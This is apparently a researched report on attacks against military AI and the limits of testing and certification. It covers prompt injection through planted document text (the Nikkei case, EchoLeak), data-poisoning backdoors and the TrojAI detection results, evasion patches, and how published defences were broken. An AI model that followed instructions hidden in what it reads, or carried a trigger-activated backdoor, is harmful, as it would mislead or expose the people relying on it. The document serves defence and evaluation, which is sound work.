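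DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a newer programme to build a red team for military AI, says that researchers have tested these attacks in relatively clean conditions but that nobody has practically demonstrated them "in operational settings". It says the security risks of AI on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown". Laboratory tests may exaggerate the danger, since the attacker often has a copy of the model and a target at close range. They may also understate it, because an enemy in a long war can try hundreds of patterns and keep the few that work.

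### Whether enemies will prefer jamming or smoke

Some doubt that an enemy would bother to deceive a model or plant a backdoor in it when simpler methods are available. Smoke hides a truck from ordinary cameras, and jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot. Neither requires any knowledge of the model. Breaking into the computer that runs the model may also be easier than fooling the model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from a study for the US Air Force, concludes that conventional cyber threats "frequently dominate" the new kinds of attack on AI, and calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection.

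This is a good argument about which methods an enemy will use most often, but a weaker reason to ignore deception. When a screen turns white or a radio link drops, the crew knows something is wrong and can hold fire or switch to another sensor. A successful deception gives no such warning. Smoke also drifts away, a jammer reveals its position by transmitting, and neither can lure a missile onto a chosen false target, as a decoy can.

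Jamming makes deception more worthwhile. Heavy jamming gives armies a reason to buy drones that recognise targets with onboard software, because these drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Enemies then gain more by fooling that software. Paint that fools it is also cheap enough for an army to use alongside smoke and jammers. Jamming and smoke will probably remain more common, but a commander can tell when they are in use.

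### Instructions hidden in documents

Fooling a language model can take even less skill, because the attacker can use plain English. The model receives its user's request and the documents it should read as one sequence of tokens. Developers train it to follow the request and treat the documents as information, but nothing in its basic structure enforces the distinction. If a captured notebook contains an instruction addressed to the model translating it, the model may follow that instruction.

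The clearest public examples come from civilian life. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found 17 research papers from 14 academic institutions that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments. Some of the instructions were in white text on a white page. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An email with planted instructions could make the assistant leak information from its user's files, even if the user clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

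Written words can also fool image-recognition models. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and their model CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned from captioned images and gave great weight to any text it could recognize.

Military staff use language models on material that an enemy can write. The intelligence reports that Maven summarises may quote captured documents, intercepted messages or social media posts. A planted sentence might make the summary omit a unit, and an officer who reads only the summary would have no reason to open the original. An agent with access to tools could do more damage. The Army's network-defence agents have to examine files and traffic that an intruder may have produced, and an agent that followed the intruder's instructions could change settings or delete evidence.

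An enemy can also rehearse attacks on language models more easily than attacks on target recognition. To test a patch against a classified vision model, the enemy has to steal the model or guess how it behaves. The language models on the Pentagon's networks come from companies that sell similar models to the public, so an enemy can buy a subscription and practise. Planting the same sentence in a thousand posts costs almost nothing, so the enemy can try the attack even though the classified version may have different safeguards and a successful rehearsal may not carry over.

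### How backdoors enter a model and escape testing

Unlike evasion and prompt injection, a backdoor changes the model itself. Attackers most often insert one by poisoning the training data. For example, an attacker could add photos of tanks with a small yellow square on the turret, all labelled "car". The model would learn what tanks look like from thousands of clean photos, and learn from the poisoned ones that a yellow square means "car", because both rules reduce its error during training. An attacker with access to the finished model can instead alter its weights directly or hide the behaviour in the design of the network.

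An outsider may be able to poison the data without breaking into anything. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that the security researcher Will Pearce presented in 2023. Many large datasets are spread across websites that other people own, and some owners let their domain names expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images on it, and developers who download the dataset later will train on the replacements.

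Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their data does not contain the trigger, and without it the model performs normally, as the attacker intends. In BadNets, the first demonstration of a backdoor, a traffic-sign classifier did well on its test data but misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. Testers who suspect a backdoor cannot try every possible trigger, and the National Academies call such testing intractable. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, checking all 125 trillion candidates at a thousand tests a second would take nearly 4,000 years. Three billion tests without a failure would support a failure rate of one in a billion in normal use, but they would not show how the model responds to a trigger phrase that only an attacker would use.

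Researchers used to express the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that very large models were relatively safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough.

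Those 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. One person can write that many, but poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken more than 150,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. This matters to any military that adapts a commercial model to its own data.

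The result is limited because the backdoor produced gibberish, a simple behaviour that operators would notice at once. A backdoor that makes a model overlook one type of vehicle, or write slightly faulty code, might take more documents. The largest model was also small by current standards, and an attacker would still have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses. The study does show that, for backdoors this simple, a huge dataset does not automatically dilute the effect of poisoned documents.

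### What the TrojAI programme found

Someone who buys a model usually can't inspect its training data. TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore tried to detect backdoors in finished models. It began in 2020 with image classifiers and went on to text analysis, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

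The tests were stricter than most academic work on the subject. Research teams built software to judge whether a model contained a backdoor. They sent it to the US standards agency NIST, which ran it on a hidden set of clean and backdoored models, using machines with no internet access. Because the teams never saw those models, they could not adjust their detectors by hand or work out the answers themselves.

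The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, without running the model on any input. It is fast and works well on small models when the detector has a good collection of clean and backdoored examples to train on. In large models, a backdoor's traces become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input pattern that forces a particular answer. The search is much like the one in an evasion attack, but the defender carries it out. If one small pattern makes the model label almost any image "car", it is probably a trigger. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power than weight analysis, but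 Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as the models grew.

In the 2024 round on language models, four teams' best detectors scored a perfect 1.0, but that round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Evaluators later ran the same four detectors on a small set of 12 models with less dependable backdoors. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors typically lowered scores by less than 0.05. An attacker might accept a weak backdoor if there are many chances to show the model the trigger.

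This fits a wider pattern of overfitting, in which a detector learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of general signs of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors still worked when the model architecture changed but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Teams had put much of their effort into tuning for each round. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from a single team, though the gain did not always carry over to new data. The Pentagon won't know which learning rate an enemy used, so a detector probably scores higher in a competition than it would in service.

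Some clean models set off false alarms because they had learned shortcuts that resemble backdoors, although no one had planted them. The report calls these natural trojans. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. These alarms are still useful to a military buyer, because an enemy who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger without touching the training data.

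One experiment tested whether an active backdoor leaves a visible trace inside a language model. The researchers used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. They built each probe by averaging the activity for inputs that set off the backdoor, averaging it for inputs that did not, and taking the difference. They then measured how far a new input's activity lay in that direction. They tried this after every layer in 40 models and kept the best score for each backdoor.

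The results depended heavily on how the backdoor had been trained. When the planted response always came directly after the trigger in the training text, the mean score was 0.998, meaning that a probe ranked about one pair of inputs in 500 wrongly. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the mean was 0.865, or about one pair in seven ranked wrongly, and an attacker can choose to train a backdoor this way. The researchers also knew each trigger and used it to produce the probes' training examples, an advantage that a real defender would lack. The experiment shows that an active backdoor is often easy to recognise from inside the model, but it offers no way to find one whose trigger is unknown.

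Removing a backdoor is harder still. In a round on image classifiers, one of the strongest methods corrected the model's internal activity as it processed each image. It kept accuracy on clean images at 96% or higher and reduced the attack's success rate to 7%, a large improvement. But if each attempt were independent, an enemy with 20 chances to show the trigger would still have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93²⁰). The method had also learned from a collection of known backdoored models, and it did worse when its reference images came from a different source. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

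They have not seen hidden triggers used in real attacks. When they ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, although other researchers have found models there that carry ordinary malicious code. These results offer some reassurance about ordinary criminals but are weaker evidence about a hostile state, which would have good reason to target a particular military supplier and avoid public repositories.

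The programme's evaluations also left out agents and language models with more than about seven billion weights, the systems that now matter most to commanders. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because they have so many possible triggers, including abstract ideas and the course of a conversation, that the older detection methods are computationally infeasible. A buyer who finds a backdoor in such a model can discard the model, but according to the report this is often impractical if it was expensive to build.

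## What tests and proofs can show about a system under attack

A buyer who can't find a backdoor by inspecting a model can still run the model many times and count its mistakes. But the count is weak evidence of whether an enemy can find an input that makes the model fail. Mathematical proof can sometimes establish whether such an input exists, but so far mainly for small networks or small changes to an input.

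### How many clean tests a claim needs

The chance that a model with failure rate p passes n independent random tests is, as before, (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a tester who sees no failure rules out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

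p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails no more than once in 1,000 times. A claim of one in a million needs about 3 million clean trials, which would take 35 days on a simulator that runs one test a second and more than 800 years on a test range that runs ten live trials a day. If one trial fails, supporting the claim of one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials instead of 3,000.

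Even simulation is impractical for measuring the lowest failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies, a tester would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

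Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also checked whether fixing bugs as they were found would help. They used data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer who knows only the test record should believe. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours give a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, and about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the next million. Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers find the frequent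 faults first. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Airliners nonetheless meet such targets, because engineers can add evidence from the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this evidence makes engineers 95% confident that the system has no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more, instead of n. A manufacturer can then fly a few aircraft for a year and use that record to justify flying more the next year. Engineers cannot get this confidence from the design of a trained model, and they must start its record again from zero each time they retrain it.

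Many military tasks don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Ashmore (2014) of Dstl argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least some meaningful cases. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test software marks the answers correctly. If a recogniser is allowed to miss one launcher in 1,000, testing it on 3,000 images is quite feasible.

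### Why the bound lapses under attack

The rule of three assumes that the tester draws inputs from the same mix that the model will receive in use, but an enemy changes that mix. Suppose one input in ten million makes a model fail. Someone who picks inputs at random will see a failure about once in ten million tries, while an enemy who finds that input and can use it repeatedly will cause a failure every time. The test result is correct as an average over random inputs, but it doesn't predict how often the model will fail when an enemy chooses them.

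Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated this on a task in which they knew the right answer for every possible input. They used two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A neural network had to work out which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues put its error rate at less than one in ten million. (The rule of three gives a slightly weaker bound, about one in 6.7 million.)

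They then ran a gradient search like the ones in evasion attacks, but kept every point on its original sphere so that the right answer never changed. The search found mistakes, and on the inner sphere the nearest one was on average 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Such rare errors can be so close to ordinary points because of the geometry of many dimensions. In 500 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever point one calls the pole. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, the packed region reaches almost to the equator, and so almost to everything else. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error can be no more than about

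Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d

Here μ is the error rate, d is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 0.14 for an error rate of one in 1,000 and at most 0.23 for one in ten million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 therefore raises this limit by only about two-thirds.

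The formula for spheres does not apply directly to photographs. Errors are not inevitable even on spheres, since a simpler type of network learned the task perfectly when it had enough data. But with only a million training points, the same simple network passed all 20 million tests and still had errors that an attacker could find. Its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion, so a system could meet the reliability target for an airliner and still be vulnerable to attack.

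Random testing can also miss rare failures in software that controls movement. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stay standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 3,000 random episodes would have had a 97% chance of seeing no fall. The researchers trained a second network to predict falls, using records of earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid. They drew many random starting positions, tried only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The median search took 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, the search took five episodes and random testing took 1,000.

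Testers can also run such searches and use the results to estimate the ordinary failure rate. If the search picks a starting position 1,000 times as often as chance would, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The search relies on earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one. If they don't, it may miss the failures that matter.

A search that finds no successful attack is also weaker evidence of security than it may seem. If a tester runs one attack 3,000 times without success, the rule of three limits the success rate of that attack, on that kind of image, to one in 1,000, but this limit doesn't apply to an attack that someone later designs with knowledge of the defence. The National Academies recommend that Air Force testers imitate an adversary at every stage, from development to retraining. They also point to a Pentagon directive of January 2023, which calls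 for tests of autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Imitating an adversary is much better than random testing alone, but the result still depends on how good the imitation is.

### The Air Force's overconfident targeting model

The mix of inputs can also change without enemy action. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

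Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. According to Defense One, the right data is scarce because few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from any angle, as developers of self-driving cars can with pedestrians. The shortage affects testing as much as training, because a tester who has only images taken at a slant can collect 3,000 error-free results without learning how the system performs on images taken from above.

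The evidence is weak. Simpson gave rough figures in a talk, without saying how many images were used or how accuracy was defined. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test with a second sensor, not use in an operation. The program is also at least five years old, so its accuracy can't be used to estimate that of today's recognisers. The underlying problem is still relevant, because a model's confidence score usually comes from the same training as its label, so both can be wrong on the same unfamiliar images. The National Academies warned in 2023 that models cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike their training data. An operator who trusts only detections above 80% confidence may therefore get no protection from that threshold when conditions change.

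### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size will alter the model's answer. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, if they stay within that limit. The best-known way to get this guarantee for a large image classifier is randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method a firm mathematical basis.

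The software makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer is then certain to stay the same for any change to the image shorter than

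r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of a change is the straight-line distance between the two images, found by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "launcher" while 10% get "bus". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so r = (0.5 / 2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)), or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all classifiers that label 90% of the old cloud "launcher", the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat border at right angles to the change, 0.64 away from the original image. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards that border, at least 75% of the copies still get the label "launcher". At 0.64 the share can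 fall to 50%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by sampling, and the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. The rule of three is valid here because the defender's own software draws the noise and the enemy can't change its distribution. If the network labels all of 3,000 noisy copies "launcher", pA is at least 0.999 with 95% confidence, and the radius is about 1.5. A thousand times as many copies, all given that label, would raise the radius only to about 2.4.

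Smoothing can be applied to very large networks because it requires no knowledge of the classifier's internal structure. It does require extra computing, and it lowers accuracy because the noise hides details. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For 49% of the test images, the smoothed classifier was right and provably stayed right under any change shorter than 0.5. The share fell to 37% for changes up to 1 and to 12% for changes up to 3. The noise needed for the 12% result also cut accuracy on unaltered images to 44%, compared with 67% at the lowest noise level.

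These lengths are small. A change of length 1 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to shift 1,000 values by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. If each value changes by 0.5, the length of the change is √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43. This is 67 times the radius in the example, though the patch would cover only about 5% of a typical ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 34 to cover this change with the same pA and pB, and since the whole range from black to white is 1, that noise would leave nothing of the picture.

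Very faint changes can also fall outside the guarantee if they cover the whole picture. Cullen and colleagues' formula for converting between measures of size implies that, for an image with d values, a guarantee of straight-line length r covers a uniform change to every value only up to r/√d. The 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.64 allows each of them to change by less than half of one brightness level. Shifting every value by one full level, which no one would notice, has a length of about 1.5. That change might well be harmless, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Rotating the picture slightly can move most of its pixels, and Cullen and colleagues note that guarantees of this type are unlikely to cover such changes.

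### Checking every case in a small network

Formal verification proves properties of the network itself, without adding noise. A verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It proves that the property holds for every input in the range, finds an input that breaks it, or fails to reach an answer in time.

Many networks are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. While no unit switches between these two states, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs and easy to analyse. But a network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, far more than any computer could check one by one, so verifiers calculate limits on what each unit can output and split the problem into cases only when they have to.

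A small example network has one input, x, between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes 2x − 1 and another computes 1 − 2x. Each replaces a negative result with zero, and the network adds the two outputs. The goal is to prove that the total never exceeds 0.3. Each unit alone can reach 0.2, so a verifier that treats them separately gets a limit of 0.4 and cannot prove this. It then splits the range at 0.5. Below 0.5 the first unit outputs zero, and above 0.5 the second does, so the total never exceeds 0.2 in either half. This proves the property for every x in the range, which testing individual values could not do because there are infinitely many of them.

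The standard example of this kind of proof is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large tables of advice. Each has about 13,000 weights and only five inputs, which describe the position, heading and speed of the two aircraft, so engineers can state a property of real situations. For example, they can require that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every such situation within the stated range of distances and speeds.

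Current tools can handle much more than this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The time limits for its 186 ACAS Xu problems averaged about two minutes each. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million weights, and its problems ranged from changes to one pixel to changes to all of them. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had written that exact methods did not scale beyond networks with about 100,000 internal activations. The contest had 11 teams, up from eight a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that two people at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with Anthropic's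 coding agent, Claude Code.

The tools may be able to prove little about a large network even if the contest includes it, because they often run out of time on harder problems. The contest's vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, give a better idea of the limits. Their designers kept them small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. They classify tiny pictures and get only about 60% right, and the problems allow each pixel value to change by just one brightness level. The largest language model in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues had about 170,000 times as many weights.

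Whether a property can be proved depends as much on the type of property as on the size of the network. A verifier can't prove that a recogniser labels every launcher correctly without a definition of a launcher in terms of pixels. Without one, it can only prove that the label on a particular photograph stays the same under small changes to the image. Such proofs cover only photographs the defender already has and slight variations of them, and the enemy's next launcher may not resemble any of these.

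Proofs also depend on how accurately the mathematics describes the real system. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers, and rounding can change an answer that is close to the border. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests allowed a small tolerance for this. In principle, one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter, though the organisers say the problem cannot be removed completely. Under these rules, tools also lose 150 points for a wrong answer and gain ten for a right one.

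Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product itself. For ACAS Xu, the description assumes the network's five inputs are true. If an enemy feeds the drone a false position for the other aircraft, the network can satisfy every proven property and still steer the drone into a collision.

### The dispute over what certificates are worth

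Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates may harm security. Three of them work at the University of Melbourne and one at DST Group, Australia's defence science agency. Their main point is that a certificate measures how far an input is from getting a different label, not whether its current label is right. Suppose an enemy's patch makes the recogniser call a launcher a "bus" in 90% of the noisy copies. The formula gives this wrong answer a radius of 0.64, the same as a right answer with the same share of votes. They give the extreme example of a useless classifier that assigns the same label to everything and can still certify every input.

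Cullen and colleagues argue that an attacker benefits from seeing the certificates. If a certificate gives a radius of 0.64, the attacker knows that no smaller change will work and can start by searching larger ones. They therefore want only trusted users to see certificates. They also worry that when developers describe a method as "guaranteed", buyers may neglect other protection, and the certificate then becomes "security theater".

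Defenders of certificates can reply that ruling out some attacks is better than ruling out none. Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics behind this. If the original label was right, no attack limited to changes shorter than the certified radius can succeed. Certificates also make it harder to get a false answer certified. The certified regions around two images with different labels cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two labels. If a genuine launcher photo and a doctored version labelled "bus" both have a radius of 0.64, they must be at least 1.28 apart. That distance makes it harder to doctor the photo invisibly, but it does not hinder an attacker who uses a patch with a length of 43.

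The objection is also weaker before a system enters service, when testers know the right labels. Cohen and colleagues could check which certified answers on ImageNet were correct, so their 49% is a security property with a stated threat model: no attacker limited to changes shorter than 0.5 could push accuracy on those images below 49%. In the field, nobody knows the right label in advance, so an operator can't use a certificate on a single image to tell whether someone has tampered with that image.

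The remaining dispute is mostly about how people will react to the word "certified". Cullen and colleagues did not test this, but the West Point cadets' response to the words "extensive testing" gives their view some indirect support. A screen that marks a detection as "certified" could easily have the same effect.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that most of this research concerns classifiers facing evasion attacks. A certificate against small changes does not show that a model is free of backdoors. Such certificates are also hard to extend to language models, because one planted sentence can reverse the meaning of a report while leaving almost all its words unchanged. Researchers have begun to certify some text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but these certificates do not cover an enemy who writes the whole document.

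A buyer can avoid much of the confusion by insisting that a certificate state its threat model. The phrase "certified robust" would mislead most officers. A wording that would not mislead them is "On our test photos, no change shorter than 0.5 can push accuracy below 49%, and we have no guarantee against patches, new paint or backdoors."

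## How a working defence stops working

Few defences for AI come with a certificate of any kind. The usual evidence is that someone attacked the protected system and failed, and since 2016 researchers have overturned such evidence many times. A defence can lapse in four ways:

- Its test was weak. The defence never worked, but the testers' attacks were too feeble to reveal that.
- Someone invents a new attack that competent testers had no means of trying earlier.
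- A known attack becomes cheap, so enemies who could not afford it before now can.
- The protected system changes, and the old evidence no longer applies to it.

A buyer can guard against a weak test by paying for a better one before fielding the system. The other three problems can arise years later, even in a system that passed an excellent test.

### Weak tests, 2015 to 2020

Defensive distillation, an early case, trains a second network to copy the probabilities that a first network gives to each label, and leaves the second network with much larger raw scores. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that it cut the success rate of an evasion attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

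Networks use exponentials to turn raw scores into probabilities. If two labels have scores that differ by 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the scores differ by 100, the runner-up's probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The slope that an attacker follows, which is how much the answer shifts when a pixel changes, shrinks in the same way. Papernot and colleagues calculated that it fell by a factor of 10³⁰. The attack software failed because the slope was nearly zero in every direction.

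Inputs were still close to the borders between labels, so an attacker only needed another way to find those borders. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack. The modified attack made the network read a handwritten digit as a digit of their choice 96.4% of the time, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that the method still stopped two older attacks. The two results are compatible because they describe different attackers. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three attacks that succeeded every time. The main fault lay in the original test, since a slightly modified old attack had already been enough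 to defeat the defence.

Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. Carlini and Wagner then used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Five detectors gave no extra protection against these, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

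One of the ten defences was a separate network that detected 98% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into one network with an extra label for "altered", then ran their usual search. The search found images that fooled both the classifier and the detector every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many designers were hiding the slope again, often without meaning to. They studied nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with a full copy of the model, but seven worked by leaving the attacker's search without a usable slope. Athalye and colleagues found a way round each version of the problem:

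- Some defences cleaned up the image with a step, such as rounding, that has no slope. The attacker can calculate the slope as if the step weren't there, because it returns almost the same image.
- Some added random changes, so each calculation gave a different slope. The attacker can average over many of them.
- Some ran the image through so many rounds of calculation that the slope vanished or exploded. The attacker can restate the problem to avoid the long calculation.

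These methods defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Five were left with an accuracy of 5% or less.

This case partly involves new attacks, because Athalye and colleagues had to develop some of the workarounds. But the original tests contained warning signs, and a military evaluator can look for the same signs in a supplier's report. Random guessing should not find errors that a guided search misses. An attacker with a full copy of the model should not do worse than one without. And if the attacker may change an image without limit, the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the launcher with a bus. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and provides little evidence about the defence.

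The share of new defences tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), using only well-known tools. Many designers had borrowed an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence and had not redesigned it for their own. One of the thirteen defences again destroyed the slope on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen for variety and reported on every one, so the result does not come from leaving out defences that held. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

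### What survived, and at what cost

Of the nine defences from 2018, the one that held up best was adversarial training. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right label for the attacked images. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is a change to the image within an agreed limit, and ℓ measures the model's error. The inner part finds the change to each image that most increases this error, and the outer part adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

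A model trained this way still labelled 47% of small colour photographs correctly under the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, which could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels. An ordinary network in the same study labelled 95% correctly without an attack.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the developer has to run an attack at every training step. If each attack takes ten rounds of calculation, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three lasting drawbacks of the method: it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and does not carry over to other threat models. Training a recogniser against faint changes to every pixel may therefore do little to help it recognise a truck with zebra stripes.

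Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack a developer uses in training often fails to find the model's errors, the model never learns to correct them.

### The Attacker Moves Second

When research turned to language models, many designers forgot these lessons and commonly tested a defence on a fixed list of hostile texts that had fooled earlier models. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) that such tests establish little. They attacked twelve published defences. The designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

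Some of the twelve defences are against prompt injection and others are against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Injection is the greater worry for a staff officer, who doesn't want to misuse the assistant but may give it a document that an enemy wrote.

The study considered three levels of access. An attacker might have a full copy of the model, or be able to send it inputs and see its numerical scores, or see only its final output. The attacks came from four families:

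- Gradient attacks calculate which word fragments to swap, much as an evasion attack adjusts pixels. They were unreliable on text, and the team used them against only one defence.
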